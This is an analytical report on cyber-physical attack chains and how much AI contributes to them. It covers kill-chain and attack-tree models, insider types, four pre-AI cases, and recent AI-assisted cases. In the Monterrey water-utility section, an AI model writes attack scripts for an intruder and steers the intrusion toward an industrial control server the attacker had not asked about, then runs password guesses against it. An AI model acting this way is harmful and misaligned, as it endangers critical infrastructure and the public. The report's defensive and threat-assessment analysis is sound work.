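# Cyber-Physical Attacks in Which AI Supplies Only One Step

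## What is a cyber-physical attack chain, and when does AI supply only one link?

A cyber-physical attack uses computers to affect physical processes, or physical access to affect computers. Examples include breaking into a water company's network to change how the pumps run, and walking into an office to connect a device to the network there. Such an attack usually takes several steps. The attacker has to pick a target, get in, find the right machine and learn how it works before doing any damage. Software, a person or a piece of equipment may carry out each step. The whole sequence is called an attack chain, and each step is a link.

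AI systems now write persuasive messages, find flaws in software and sometimes operate inside a network themselves. People and equipment still do much of the other work in a cyber-physical attack, so it is hard to say how much of the attack is due to the AI.

### From the office network to the machinery

The best-known description of an attack chain comes from three analysts at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and divided a computer intrusion into seven stages:

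1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, because the software has a flaw or because a user lets it run.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to the attacker, who can now work inside the network.
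7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, typically stealing data.

A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its stages. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that a big improvement in one stage may therefore achieve nothing, and this applies equally when the improvement comes from AI. Suppose an attacker has an exploit for an unknown flaw but reuses old tools and servers at the other stages. A defender who recognises the old tools still stops the intrusion. The argument assumes that attackers reuse things because replacing them is expensive. If AI made it cheap to build new tools for every attempt, the defender would lose some of that advantage.

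The seven stages describe attacks on information technology (IT), meaning ordinary office computers, email and databases. Machinery runs on operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. This includes industrial controllers, building automation and the systems that control who can open which door.

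In IT, data come first and rebooting a faulty machine is normal, while in OT, human safety comes first, then the process, and operators may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and operators cannot always install security updates promptly.

OT was once largely isolated, but companies have since connected it to their business systems, so they now have to build a boundary between IT and OT. Stouffer and colleagues recommend putting a buffer network (a "demilitarised zone") between the two so that no traffic passes directly between them, along with firewalls, gateways that pass data in only one direction, and separate logins for each side. They also recommend locks, card readers and guards, since a person standing next to the equipment can bypass much of the network protection.

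Crossing that boundary doesn't give an attacker control over what the machinery does. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, therefore split an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. Stage 1 resembles the Lockheed Martin chain. The intruder plans, prepares, breaks in, establishes control and then explores, often collecting engineering documents from the office network. In Stage 2, the attacker develops a capability for one installation, tests it, and only then delivers and uses it.

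Stage 2 exists because every plant is different. To cause a predictable physical effect, the attacker has to understand the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety systems that would step in. Testing needs similar or identical equipment, which the attacker may have to buy, and the work can leave a long gap between the break-in and the attack. The difficulty depends heavily on the goal, and Assante and Lee consider it far easier to knock a control system out of service than to manipulate the process in a planned way. An attacker can skip Stage 1 if the equipment is directly exposed to the internet, or if a hacked supplier already held the necessary information.

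A break-in and a physical effect should count as separate achievements. The Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges achieved both, but as far as Assante and Lee could tell in 2015, the Havex espionage campaign had never gone beyond the break-in.

Analysts who need finer detail use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It separates tactics (an attacker's goals, such as obtaining passwords) from techniques (how the attacker pursues them). According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK is a more detailed complement to the kill chain, and its tactics come in no fixed order because an attacker's aims change during an operation and some tactics may never occur. Version 20, the current one, lists 227 techniques for office and cloud systems and 78 for industrial control systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Two of the industrial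 tactics concern the physical process itself. One covers attempts to stop safety functions and operators from responding to a hazard, and the other covers attempts to manipulate, disable or damage the process.

### Steps that are all required, and steps that can replace one another

A chain shows a single route, but attackers usually have several to choose from. The security researcher Bruce Schneier proposed the attack tree, a diagram that can show them all, in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal sits at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. At an OR node, any one branch is enough. For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting through the metal, learning the combination or having tampered with the installation. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in on a conversation and get the owner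 to say the numbers.

The costs of the individual steps determine the costs of the nodes above them. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the employer pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief hires thugs to make threats instead.

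The same arithmetic applies when AI makes a step cheaper. Suppose an attack requires a deceptive phone call costing $1,000, an intrusion costing $9,000, and $40,000 of work to learn and rehearse the industrial process. If AI makes the call free, the total cost falls by two per cent. But suppose the call is an alternative to a $30,000 bribe and used to cost more than the bribe. Making the call free would then lead a sensible criminal to choose it over the bribe. The effect of AI on a link therefore depends on where the link sits in the attack tree as well as on how good the AI is.

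The tree also has to fit the attacker. Schneier points out that organised criminals will risk prison but bored graduate students mostly won't, so an analyst needs to consider bribery only for the criminals. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) later added nodes for defenders' countermeasures.

### Digital, human and physical links

Bribing an employee, drilling through a lock and running a program can all be steps in the same attack tree. It helps to sort these links by what must act for the attack to proceed. In a digital link, software acts, for example by scanning a network or running malicious code. In a human link, a person does something such as opening a door or approving a password reset. In a physical link, someone moves or installs an object, or a device acts on the equipment around it.

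By this rule, a phone call in a cloned voice belongs to a human link, even though software produced the voice, because nothing happens until the listener acts. A single named stage, such as delivery, can also contain several links. Hutchins and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's incident team found email attachments, websites and USB drives to be the three most common delivery routes for advanced attackers between 2004 and 2010. An attachment may need a person to open it, and a USB drive needs someone to carry it.

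Many human links depend on an insider, a person with legitimate access who helps an attack. Official definitions differ on whether that person must intend harm. The older British guidance, CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, limits the term to people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes, or intend to. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also includes unintentional harm. The broader definition suits attack chains better, because an employee who holds the door for someone posing as a repairman has moved the attack forward, whatever the employee believed.

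Insiders come to help in four main ways.

- Willing insiders act out of grievance or for gain. Some begin alone, while others are what CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* calls collusive: they work with an outsider, often a criminal group that recruited them.
- Coerced insiders act under threat. NZSIS's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026), an assessment by that country's security service, puts them together with people who take a reward, under the heading "influenced". It is worth keeping the two apart, because a person under threat may want a way out and a person on the payroll may not.
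- Planted insiders take the job in order to do the damage. NPSA, Britain's National Protective Security Authority, treats this as a malicious type alongside bribery.
- Deceived insiders don't know they are helping. In one case that NZSIS investigated, a government worker accepted online work without realising that the real employer was a foreign state.

AI is most directly relevant to deceived insiders, because text, voice and video are the means of deceiving them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA's guide for organisations now covers visitor screening and the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. AI may help an attacker win over or fool an insider, but in all four cases a person must still have legitimate access.

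### The removal test

Schneier explored the effects of countermeasures by changing one value in an attack tree and recalculating the result at the top. AI's part in an attack can be tested in the same way, by imagining the attack without AI and asking whether each link would still get done, who would do it, and how much money, time, skill and risk of capture it would involve. AI supplies only one link if removing it changes the answers for that link only.

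An attack can use AI for a step without needing AI for it, as when a person could have done the same job in an afternoon.

How much difference the AI makes depends on the attacker. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, on an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, found that current AI models offer no new OT-specific capability but can make OT more visible to intruders already inside the IT network. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, the intruder had no demonstrated OT expertise but still pursued a route towards the OT within hours. Without AI, a specialist in control systems would have lost some time, while this intruder might never have looked for the OT at all.

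The result of the test also depends on how large a link is. "Breaking into the network" is one link in a coarse diagram, several stages in the kill chain and perhaps dozens of techniques in ATT&CK. Whoever applies the test has to choose the level of detail first, or almost any contribution can count as a single link. At the level of the kill chain's stages, the test gives quite different results for three borderline types.

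**AI that drafts a message** clearly supplies no more than one link, and really only part of one, because the recipient still has to respond. Without the AI, a person writes the email, which takes longer and may read badly if the writer doesn't know the language well. The target research, the malicious code and everything after delivery stay the same. The attacker's most likely gain is the ability to make more attempts.

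AI can advise people at every stage of an attack while they carry out every link themselves, so a list of who did what would not show AI at all. Without this advice, an expert would continue more slowly. A novice might get stuck at several places, and the attack would fail at any problem they couldn't solve alone. AI therefore supplies some of the skill behind every link rather than supplying one link.

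Suppose AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves over many steps, handle the whole digital part of an attack, from scanning to password theft. A bribed employee plugs in a device, and an engineer works out how to disturb the machinery. Without the agents, the attacker would need skilled human intruders for days or weeks, but the employee and the engineer would do the same work. Strictly, AI fails the single-link test because removing it changes many links at once. All of those links are digital, though, so it is more accurate to say that AI supplies the digital part, and that the attack may still stall at the employee's or the engineer's step.

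Records of misuse show the difference between advising and operating. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 69% had used AI to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The sample covers one company's models, and only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the shares may not hold for attackers in general. The account holder with the highest risk score had built a system in which AI agents ran most of an espionage campaign. That attacker used 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers used. The campaign stood out because the AI joined the steps together and decided what to do next, which had no entry in version 18 of ATT&CK, the version the study used. Version 20 has since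 added some AI-enabled techniques.

To judge how dangerous a model is, a developer should estimate its uplift, which is how much more often, faster or more widely a particular attacker succeeds with the AI than without it, given the people and equipment the attacker already has. Testing whether the model can carry out an entire attack alone can understate the danger, because the model may fail at a locked door that a gang paying an employee at the site could already get through. The developer may also overstate the danger by testing only how well the model writes deceptive messages, when the attack depends on process knowledge that neither the model nor the gang has.

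"Without it" can mean without one particular model or without any AI model. A company deciding whether to release a model has to imagine removing only that model, in which case the attacker may switch to a competitor's model that is still on the market. A government assessing how AI as a whole has affected the security of its power stations has to imagine removing every model. The same attack can therefore show almost no uplift in the company's comparison and a great deal in the government's.

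## How did attacks combine deception, insiders and equipment before AI?

Four attacks between 2000 and 2017 are well enough documented in public to show what attackers could do without AI, which gives a baseline for judging what AI adds. An angry engineer carried out the first alone, and governments were probably behind the other three.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire was a rural district of about 120,000 people, 100 kilometres north of Brisbane in Australia. Its sewerage system had 142 pumping stations, which exchanged instructions and alarms with a central computer by two-way radio. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation of that system for about two years while working for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January 2000, according to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security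 Attack Case Study*, which draws largely on court evidence.

Soon afterwards, pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms no longer reached the central computer. Boden was driving around the district with a laptop, a radio and one of Hunter Watertech's small computers, the kind that controlled the pumping stations. With this equipment he could pose as a pumping station and send false messages to the rest of the system. Abrams and Weiss report at least 46 trips between 28 February and 23 April.

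The worst result came on 26 March, when about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed. It polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022). The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, clean-up, monitoring and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000.

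Boden supplied every part of the attack himself and didn't have to persuade anyone to do anything. He had already spent two years learning the system at his employer's expense when he resigned, and the first faults came only about two months later. Witnesses at the trial said the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff were likely to.

The defenders first blamed the faults on the installation, and the system kept no logs that could have revealed an attacker. An engineer then began recording the radio traffic, and on 16 March, nearly two months after the first faults, Hunter Watertech confirmed that a person was causing them. The council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but this did not prevent the overflow ten days later.

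The intrusions stopped when police arrested Boden on 23 April. Abrams and Weiss give two versions of the arrest. In their overview, a policeman happens to stop him for a traffic offence. In the passage based on court evidence, which is probably more reliable, he is already under surveillance. The court sentenced him to two years in prison. In May 2002 an appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions but let the sentence stand, according to Queensland Judgments. The appeal concerned whether the evidence supported the verdicts, so some of the faults may have had other causes.

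### Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010

Stuxnet is malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. Estimates of the number of centrifuges damaged start in the hundreds. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* gives a figure of about 1,000, and Bob gives about 2,000 in *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*.

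Public knowledge of how the software got into the plant comes from journalists, who relied mainly on anonymous intelligence sources. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that the CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004, and that an Iranian engineer whom the AIVD had recruited then posed as a mechanic working for a front company.

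A first front company had failed because the Iranians were suspicious of how it was set up, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019). The second offered to install peripheral equipment and got the engineer into the complex several times. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt their software. Around September 2007, he reportedly carried the finished version in on a USB stick.

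In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant revised the story. After interviewing dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch services, it identified the engineer as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One source said van Sabben had installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes an objection from Ralph Langner, a researcher who had analysed the software in depth, that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, could not confirm the pump story because the information is still classified.

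The claim that a recruited engineer entered the plant under a pretext is better supported than the rest. It appears in both rounds of reporting and several intelligence sources backed it, although the same journalist, Huib Modderkolk, worked on both rounds. The engineer's reported identity has changed once, and the method of delivery is still disputed. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher at Erasmus School of Law, considers even the AIVD's active participation an assumption. The engineer may not have known what he was carrying, in which case the people who planted him at Natanz deceived him too.

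By this account, the preparation took about three years, from the request in 2004 to the delivery in 2007. It also involved expensive rehearsal. According to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a Georgetown University study (Cary and Cebul, 2020), the developers reportedly tested Stuxnet on many of the machines used in enrichment. One of de Volkskrant's sources said Hayden had put the development cost at $1–2 billion, a figure that malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubt.

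Stuxnet eventually infected hundreds of thousands of computers, but the known physical damage was at Natanz, the plant whose equipment the developers had studied. An employee of a small antivirus company discovered the software in June 2010, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *How much do you know about Stuxnet?* (2024). By then it had set Iran's nuclear programme back several years, according to the Erasmus School of Law.

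### The Ukrainian power grid, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The most detailed public analysis is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, a North American electricity-security centre, and SANS, a security training institute. Two of its three writers, Assante and Lee, had devised the two-stage chain for industrial attacks the year before. The report counts at least 27 disconnected substations and suggests the true number was higher. One company alone had reported 30.

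The attack apparently began by deceiving office staff with emails that seemed to come from a trusted source. When someone opened an attached document, a message encouraged them to switch on a feature that let malicious code run, so the attackers did not need a flaw in the software. They then stole passwords and used the companies' own remote connections to cross from the office network to the control network.

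The attackers gained access more than six months before the blackout, and E-ISAC and SANS date the start of the operation to March. During that time they learned to operate three different control systems and wrote software to disable communication devices at the substations. The analysts were highly confident that the attackers had also tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

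On the day of the attack, several people opened the circuit breakers remotely, and the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The intruders also wiped computers and disabled the substation devices, which slowed the recovery. Thousands of automated or organised calls tied up one company's customer telephone line. The malware could not have caused the outage by itself, because people had to work the controls.

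The evidence for the emails' role in the attack is a little weaker than many retellings suggest. CISA relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. All three electricity companies had found the emailed malware on their networks, but the American investigators only suspected that the attackers had used it to obtain the passwords. They added that any program giving remote access would have served the same purpose. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors, and the Department of Justice later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

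The companies' staff limited the damage by switching to manual operation and restored power within hours. The companies still had to run their networks under restrictions two months later. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a very small share of the country's consumers.

### Triton, 2017

The Triton malware targeted safety controllers, which monitor a refinery's process separately from the ordinary controls and shut it down when conditions become dangerous. In 2017 intruders reached these controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. American prosecutors did not name the site, but the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it, according to Hart Energy. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) also names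 the company.

Fortune (2022) reports that the prosecutors accuse Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry, of hacking the refinery with unnamed accomplices between May and September 2017. No court has tested the charges. According to Dark Reading, the prosecutors say the intruders used their access to the office network to get into the plant's systems and twice set off emergency shutdowns. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) dates the disruption of the safety system to August.

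Cary and Cebul explain that an error in the malicious code exposed the attack by putting the safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut down the plant without lasting damage. If the code had worked, the attackers would have had access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical harm. About 18,000 other sites used the same safety device, but the attackers would have had to modify the software for each new target.

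As far as is publicly known, the attackers had no insider help and used software to carry out the steps inside the plant. The months named in the charges are a minimum for the preparation time, because someone also had to write software for a specialised controller.

### Where the time and knowledge went

| Attack | Way in | Source of knowledge about the process | Known preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
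| Maroochy | Radio, using the contractor's equipment | Two years of installing the system | About two months after resigning |
| Stuxnet | Reportedly a recruited engineer | Visits to the plant and tests on similar machines | About three years |
| Ukraine | Probably deceptive emails, then stolen passwords | Months inside the companies' networks | About nine months |
| Triton | From the office network; first entry unclear | Not public | At least three months |

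In the first three cases, learning how the target worked seems to have taken most of the time. Stage 2 of Assante and Lee's chain requires this knowledge, which Cary and Cebul call by the industry's term, "process comprehension". E-ISAC and SANS were more impressed by the Ukraine attackers' long reconnaissance, and the coordinated attack it made possible, than by their tools.

Experienced groups also made mistakes at this point in the chain. Triton's code failed on the safety controller. In December 2016 Russian military hackers briefly blacked out part of Kyiv, but their attempt to disrupt the grid's protective features failed. Even reconnaissance can go wrong. In 2014 a copy of the Havex spying software reportedly shut down an industrial plant by accident.

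The 2016 attack is also the best evidence that an attacker doesn't need to fully understand the target's physical process. Its software combined information from the previous year's attack with an automated search for equipment on the network, which was enough to cause a brief blackout. Cary and Cebul still consider a full study of the target, like the one behind Stuxnet, the surest way to prepare an attack.

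An insider could replace much of this work. Boden already had the knowledge and the equipment, so he could skip the break-in and almost all of the study. The engineer at Natanz reportedly got information out of a guarded plant and software into it, but other people still had to write and test the software. The attackers in Ukraine had no known insider and spent months watching the companies' networks instead. An attack tree would often show an insider and a long reconnaissance as alternatives under an OR node.

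Deception doesn't seem to have limited the attackers in Ukraine. The emails were part of a wider campaign against many Ukrainian organisations. CISA learned of three further organisations that intruders had entered without disrupting operations, so the attackers evidently had more access than they used, though they may not have wanted to disrupt those three. At Maroochy, Boden had to make machines accept false messages, but he didn't have to deceive any people.

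If the reporting is right, Stuxnet is the exception. The first front company failed to convince the Iranians, and the operation had to wait for a second company. But the deception required a business with a believable reason to be at Natanz and a technician who could do the work, so well-written messages would have supplied only a small part of it.

The removal test can be run in reverse on these cases by adding AI and asking what would have changed. An AI that wrote better emails would not have helped Boden, and would have helped little in Ukraine, where the emails apparently worked anyway. An AI that helped the attackers in Ukraine study the control systems faster could have saved them months. Cary and Cebul expected in 2020 that machine learning would help in roughly this way, by letting attackers model a process and rehearse against the model. They thought it would make the best groups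 fail less often and do little for weaker ones.

### The attacks nobody recorded

It is hard to draw conclusions about deception from these four cases because the attackers got in every time. Failed deception, such as an email that every recipient deletes, rarely becomes a case study. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, deception succeeds in ten, and five of those ten then fail because the attackers don't understand the machinery. The public record might show five successes and five failures at the machinery, but omit the 990 attempts in which deception failed.

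So the old cases can't establish that deceiving people was easy. They are better evidence about what happened after entry, when attackers spent months or years on the target's equipment. Failed attempts missing from the record also matter more when each failure has serious consequences. An attacker can easily send another email, so a low success rate might not have delayed the campaign in Ukraine. A front company that arouses suspicion is a more serious setback because it may make the target more cautious.

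The record of successful attacks has gaps too. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) could cover only incidents that someone had disclosed and documented, and no comprehensive public collection existed when it was compiled. Maroochy might easily have been missing from any such list, because the council could have gone on blaming the installation if Boden had stopped in February.

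Sabotage can stay hidden for much longer than that. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne identified Fast16, a program used in a 2005 attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. Fast16 appears to have introduced small errors into engineering and physics calculations. It spread across a network so that a second computer would give the same wrong answer when someone checked the result. The attackers didn't have to seize control of a machine, and there was no blackout or spill to investigate. If other hidden attacks resemble Fast16, their hardest step may have been knowing which calculations mattered to the target, and the four famous cases offer little evidence of how attackers learned that.

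## In which public cases has AI supplied a link?

The attackers in those four cases worked before generative AI was widely available. More recent attackers have used it, and three of their cases are documented well enough to apply the removal test. North Korean workers have used AI to help them get remote jobs under false identities. In 2024, criminals used an AI-faked video call to trick an employee of the engineering company Arup into transferring money. In January 2026, an intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used AI models for much of the digital work.

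### North Korean remote workers

North Korea directs thousands of IT workers who try to get remote jobs at Western companies, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). A typical worker applies under a stolen identity, passes the interviews and has the employer send a laptop to an American address. A helper there keeps the laptop online, and the worker controls it from abroad. Investigators call a home that hosts these laptops a "laptop farm".

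Much of this is wage fraud. The workers draw a salary, often for work they really do, and the North Korean government takes an estimated 85–90% of the revenue. But each also has an employee's access to the company's systems, which makes them planted insiders. The FBI reports that they almost always take data out of the company, because most have to record their screens to show their superiors they are working. Some go on to extort the employer.

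The newest charges date from 13 October 2026. The Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment, two arrests, searches of suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. The FBI counted 14 people charged and more than 40 suspected farms. Prosecutors say that two Americans hosted laptops between 2019 and 2026 and helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026). That is roughly $43,000 per company, well under a year's pay for an American software engineer. No court has tested these charges, and the department didn't tell Greig whether the indictment was connected to the Texas searches.

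An earlier, bigger case affected more than 300 companies and involved $17 million, according to ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*. In July 2025 a federal court in Washington sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run the laptop farm in that case from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Greig reports that courts have since sent several other Americans to prison and have sentenced at least one serving soldier who let North Korean workers use his identity. The prosecuted cases are a small part of the scheme, which the US Treasury estimates brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to Hyde (2026), in *FBI: North Korean IT Workers Infiltrating Western Workforces*.

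AI's contribution is much less clear. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reported that many of the applicants used AI tools to disguise their voices or change their appearance on calls. Hyde, citing a Federal News Network report, also mentions AI-written CVs and live face-swapping during interviews. Neither gives numbers, and the published court figures don't separate jobs workers got with AI from those they got without it.

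KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, advertised for a software engineer in 2024. Its chief executive described the resulting hire in unusual detail in Sjouwerman (2024), *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. Staff interviewed the successful applicant four times by video, checked references and ran a background check, which found nothing because the identity belonged to a real American.

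The new employee switched on the company laptop on the evening of 15 July and at once tried to load malicious software. KnowBe4's monitoring raised an alert at 9:55. When the security team wrote to offer help, the employee gave an odd explanation about a slow router. The team asked for a call, but the employee avoided it. At about 10:20 the team cut the laptop off from the network. The company lost no data, partly because new staff have access to very little. Grimes adds in a later account, *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, that someone had connected a small device to the laptop so that the worker and any helpers could control it from elsewhere.

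The attack on KnowBe4 is the clearest confirmed case that combines AI-assisted deception, an insider and a physical device, but AI was used only for one photograph. A real person appeared in all four interviews. Someone had used AI to put that person's face onto a stock picture, so that the applicant seemed to be wearing glasses and formal clothes. Sjouwerman writes that the interviewers matched the applicant to the photo on the application, while Grimes writes that the photo arrived during onboarding, after KnowBe4 had chosen its candidate. On either account, an ordinary photograph of the same person would have worked just as well, and the attack would have failed at the same point.

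The scheme's age is the best evidence that North Korea could run the whole scheme without generative AI. The State Department, the Treasury and the FBI published 16 pages of guidance about these workers in May 2022, as Grimes recalls, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The laptop hosting in the latest indictment goes back to 2019. In those years, though, the workers mostly sought freelance work and were known for avoiding cameras.

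AI may since have helped the workers get full-time jobs, which usually require a video interview. It could also let each worker send out many more applications. However, the workers can also hire people to do both. The FBI says they pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible and to sit interviews in their place. They also pay Americans to appear on camera. In an attack tree, the AI disguise and the hired stand-in would be alternatives under an OR node, so removing one would push the workers towards the other.

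Some people are still paid to fill in job applications by hand. The FBI attributes the growing use of helpers in general to better detection, police pressure and the wish to hold more jobs at once. Helpers can also do things that no AI model can, such as giving fingerprints, taking a urine test or keeping a laptop in a house that looks like an employee's home. The workers now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that a single raid does less damage. They look for Americans who are short of money, and they have threatened some helpers with violence to make them carry on. This effort suggests that the main constraint is finding people and addresses in the right country.

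### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, got a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but stopped doubting after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police made the case public in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

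The police believed that the criminals had downloaded existing videos of the executives and used AI to add voices, producing deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people. The criminals used no physical device, and Arup said that nobody had broken into its internal systems. They didn't need to break in because the employee already had the authority to pay. Under the broader American definition, that makes the employee a deceived insider.

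The removal test gives a clearer result here than it does for the remote workers. The employee already distrusted the written message, so without the call the fraud would probably have failed, at least with this employee. AI strengthened only the call, and everything else, including the bank accounts and the people who moved the money on, would have been the same without it.

Still, it was the call that convinced the employee, and criminals can fake a call without AI. According to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency this way over 18 months, about 16 times what Arup lost. They hijack the account of someone the target knows, invite the target to a meeting, and play real webcam footage of that person, which they secretly recorded when they deceived him or her earlier.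 The impostor pretends there is a technical fault and uses the chat to talk the target into installing malicious software. Meanwhile, the hackers record the target's webcam to use on the next victim. The FBI has seized more than 900 of these videos.

The same hackers have begun to make deepfakes, mainly of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business, whose photos and videos are public. But the FBI says the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine stolen footage. Without AI, the hackers could not impersonate people they had never recorded, but most of the operation would continue.

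The criminals in the Arup case could have staged a call without AI, but they would have needed suitable recordings of the right executives, and probably a hijacked account as well. With AI, they apparently managed with videos they could download. AI mainly gave them a wider choice of people to impersonate, which matters most to criminals who have no collection of stolen footage. Experiments are needed to measure how often a deepfake convinces people who would have rejected a plainer approach, because one successful fraud provides no information about the calls that failed.

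### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. One was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, whose office network the attacker entered in January. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February and published their findings in April. They asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, for help with the utility's case.

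Dragos examined more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and deploy the attack software, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and relied on publicly known techniques. Claude revised it when something didn't work, and work that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

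The attacker told Claude to explore the office network, where Claude came across a server that passed data between the industrial equipment and the office systems. Claude recognised what the server was for and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses at the login page, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

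AI supplied much of the digital part of this attack rather than a single link, while a person chose the victims and set the tasks. Dragos mentions no insider or planted device.

The techniques used to steal the office data were well known, so the attacker might well have stolen it without AI, only more slowly. How much more slowly depends on the attacker's own skill, and nobody knows who the attacker was. The attacker probably approached the OT only because the model noticed the server, so AI changed the choice of target.

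That didn't help the attacker, because none of the passwords worked. If one had, the attacker might have been able to cause some crude disruption, since the platform behind the login can be used to monitor and control industrial equipment. But to cause a planned effect on the water supply, someone would still have had to do the Stage 2 work that took months or years in the older cases. The Monterrey case doesn't show whether Claude could have done that work, because the attack stopped before reaching that stage.

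Dragos also warned against exaggerating the case, writing that it did not see autonomous AI compromising or disrupting infrastructure in the real attacks it investigates. That has since changed, at least for office networks.

### Largely automated intrusions in late 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI published a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI in general.) It describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks", in which AI agents handle several phases of an intrusion, from the first look at a target to the theft of data. Since at least October, attackers have used such agents against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

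JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert that gives more detail about one freely available AI framework. Attackers using it sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI believes the framework lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

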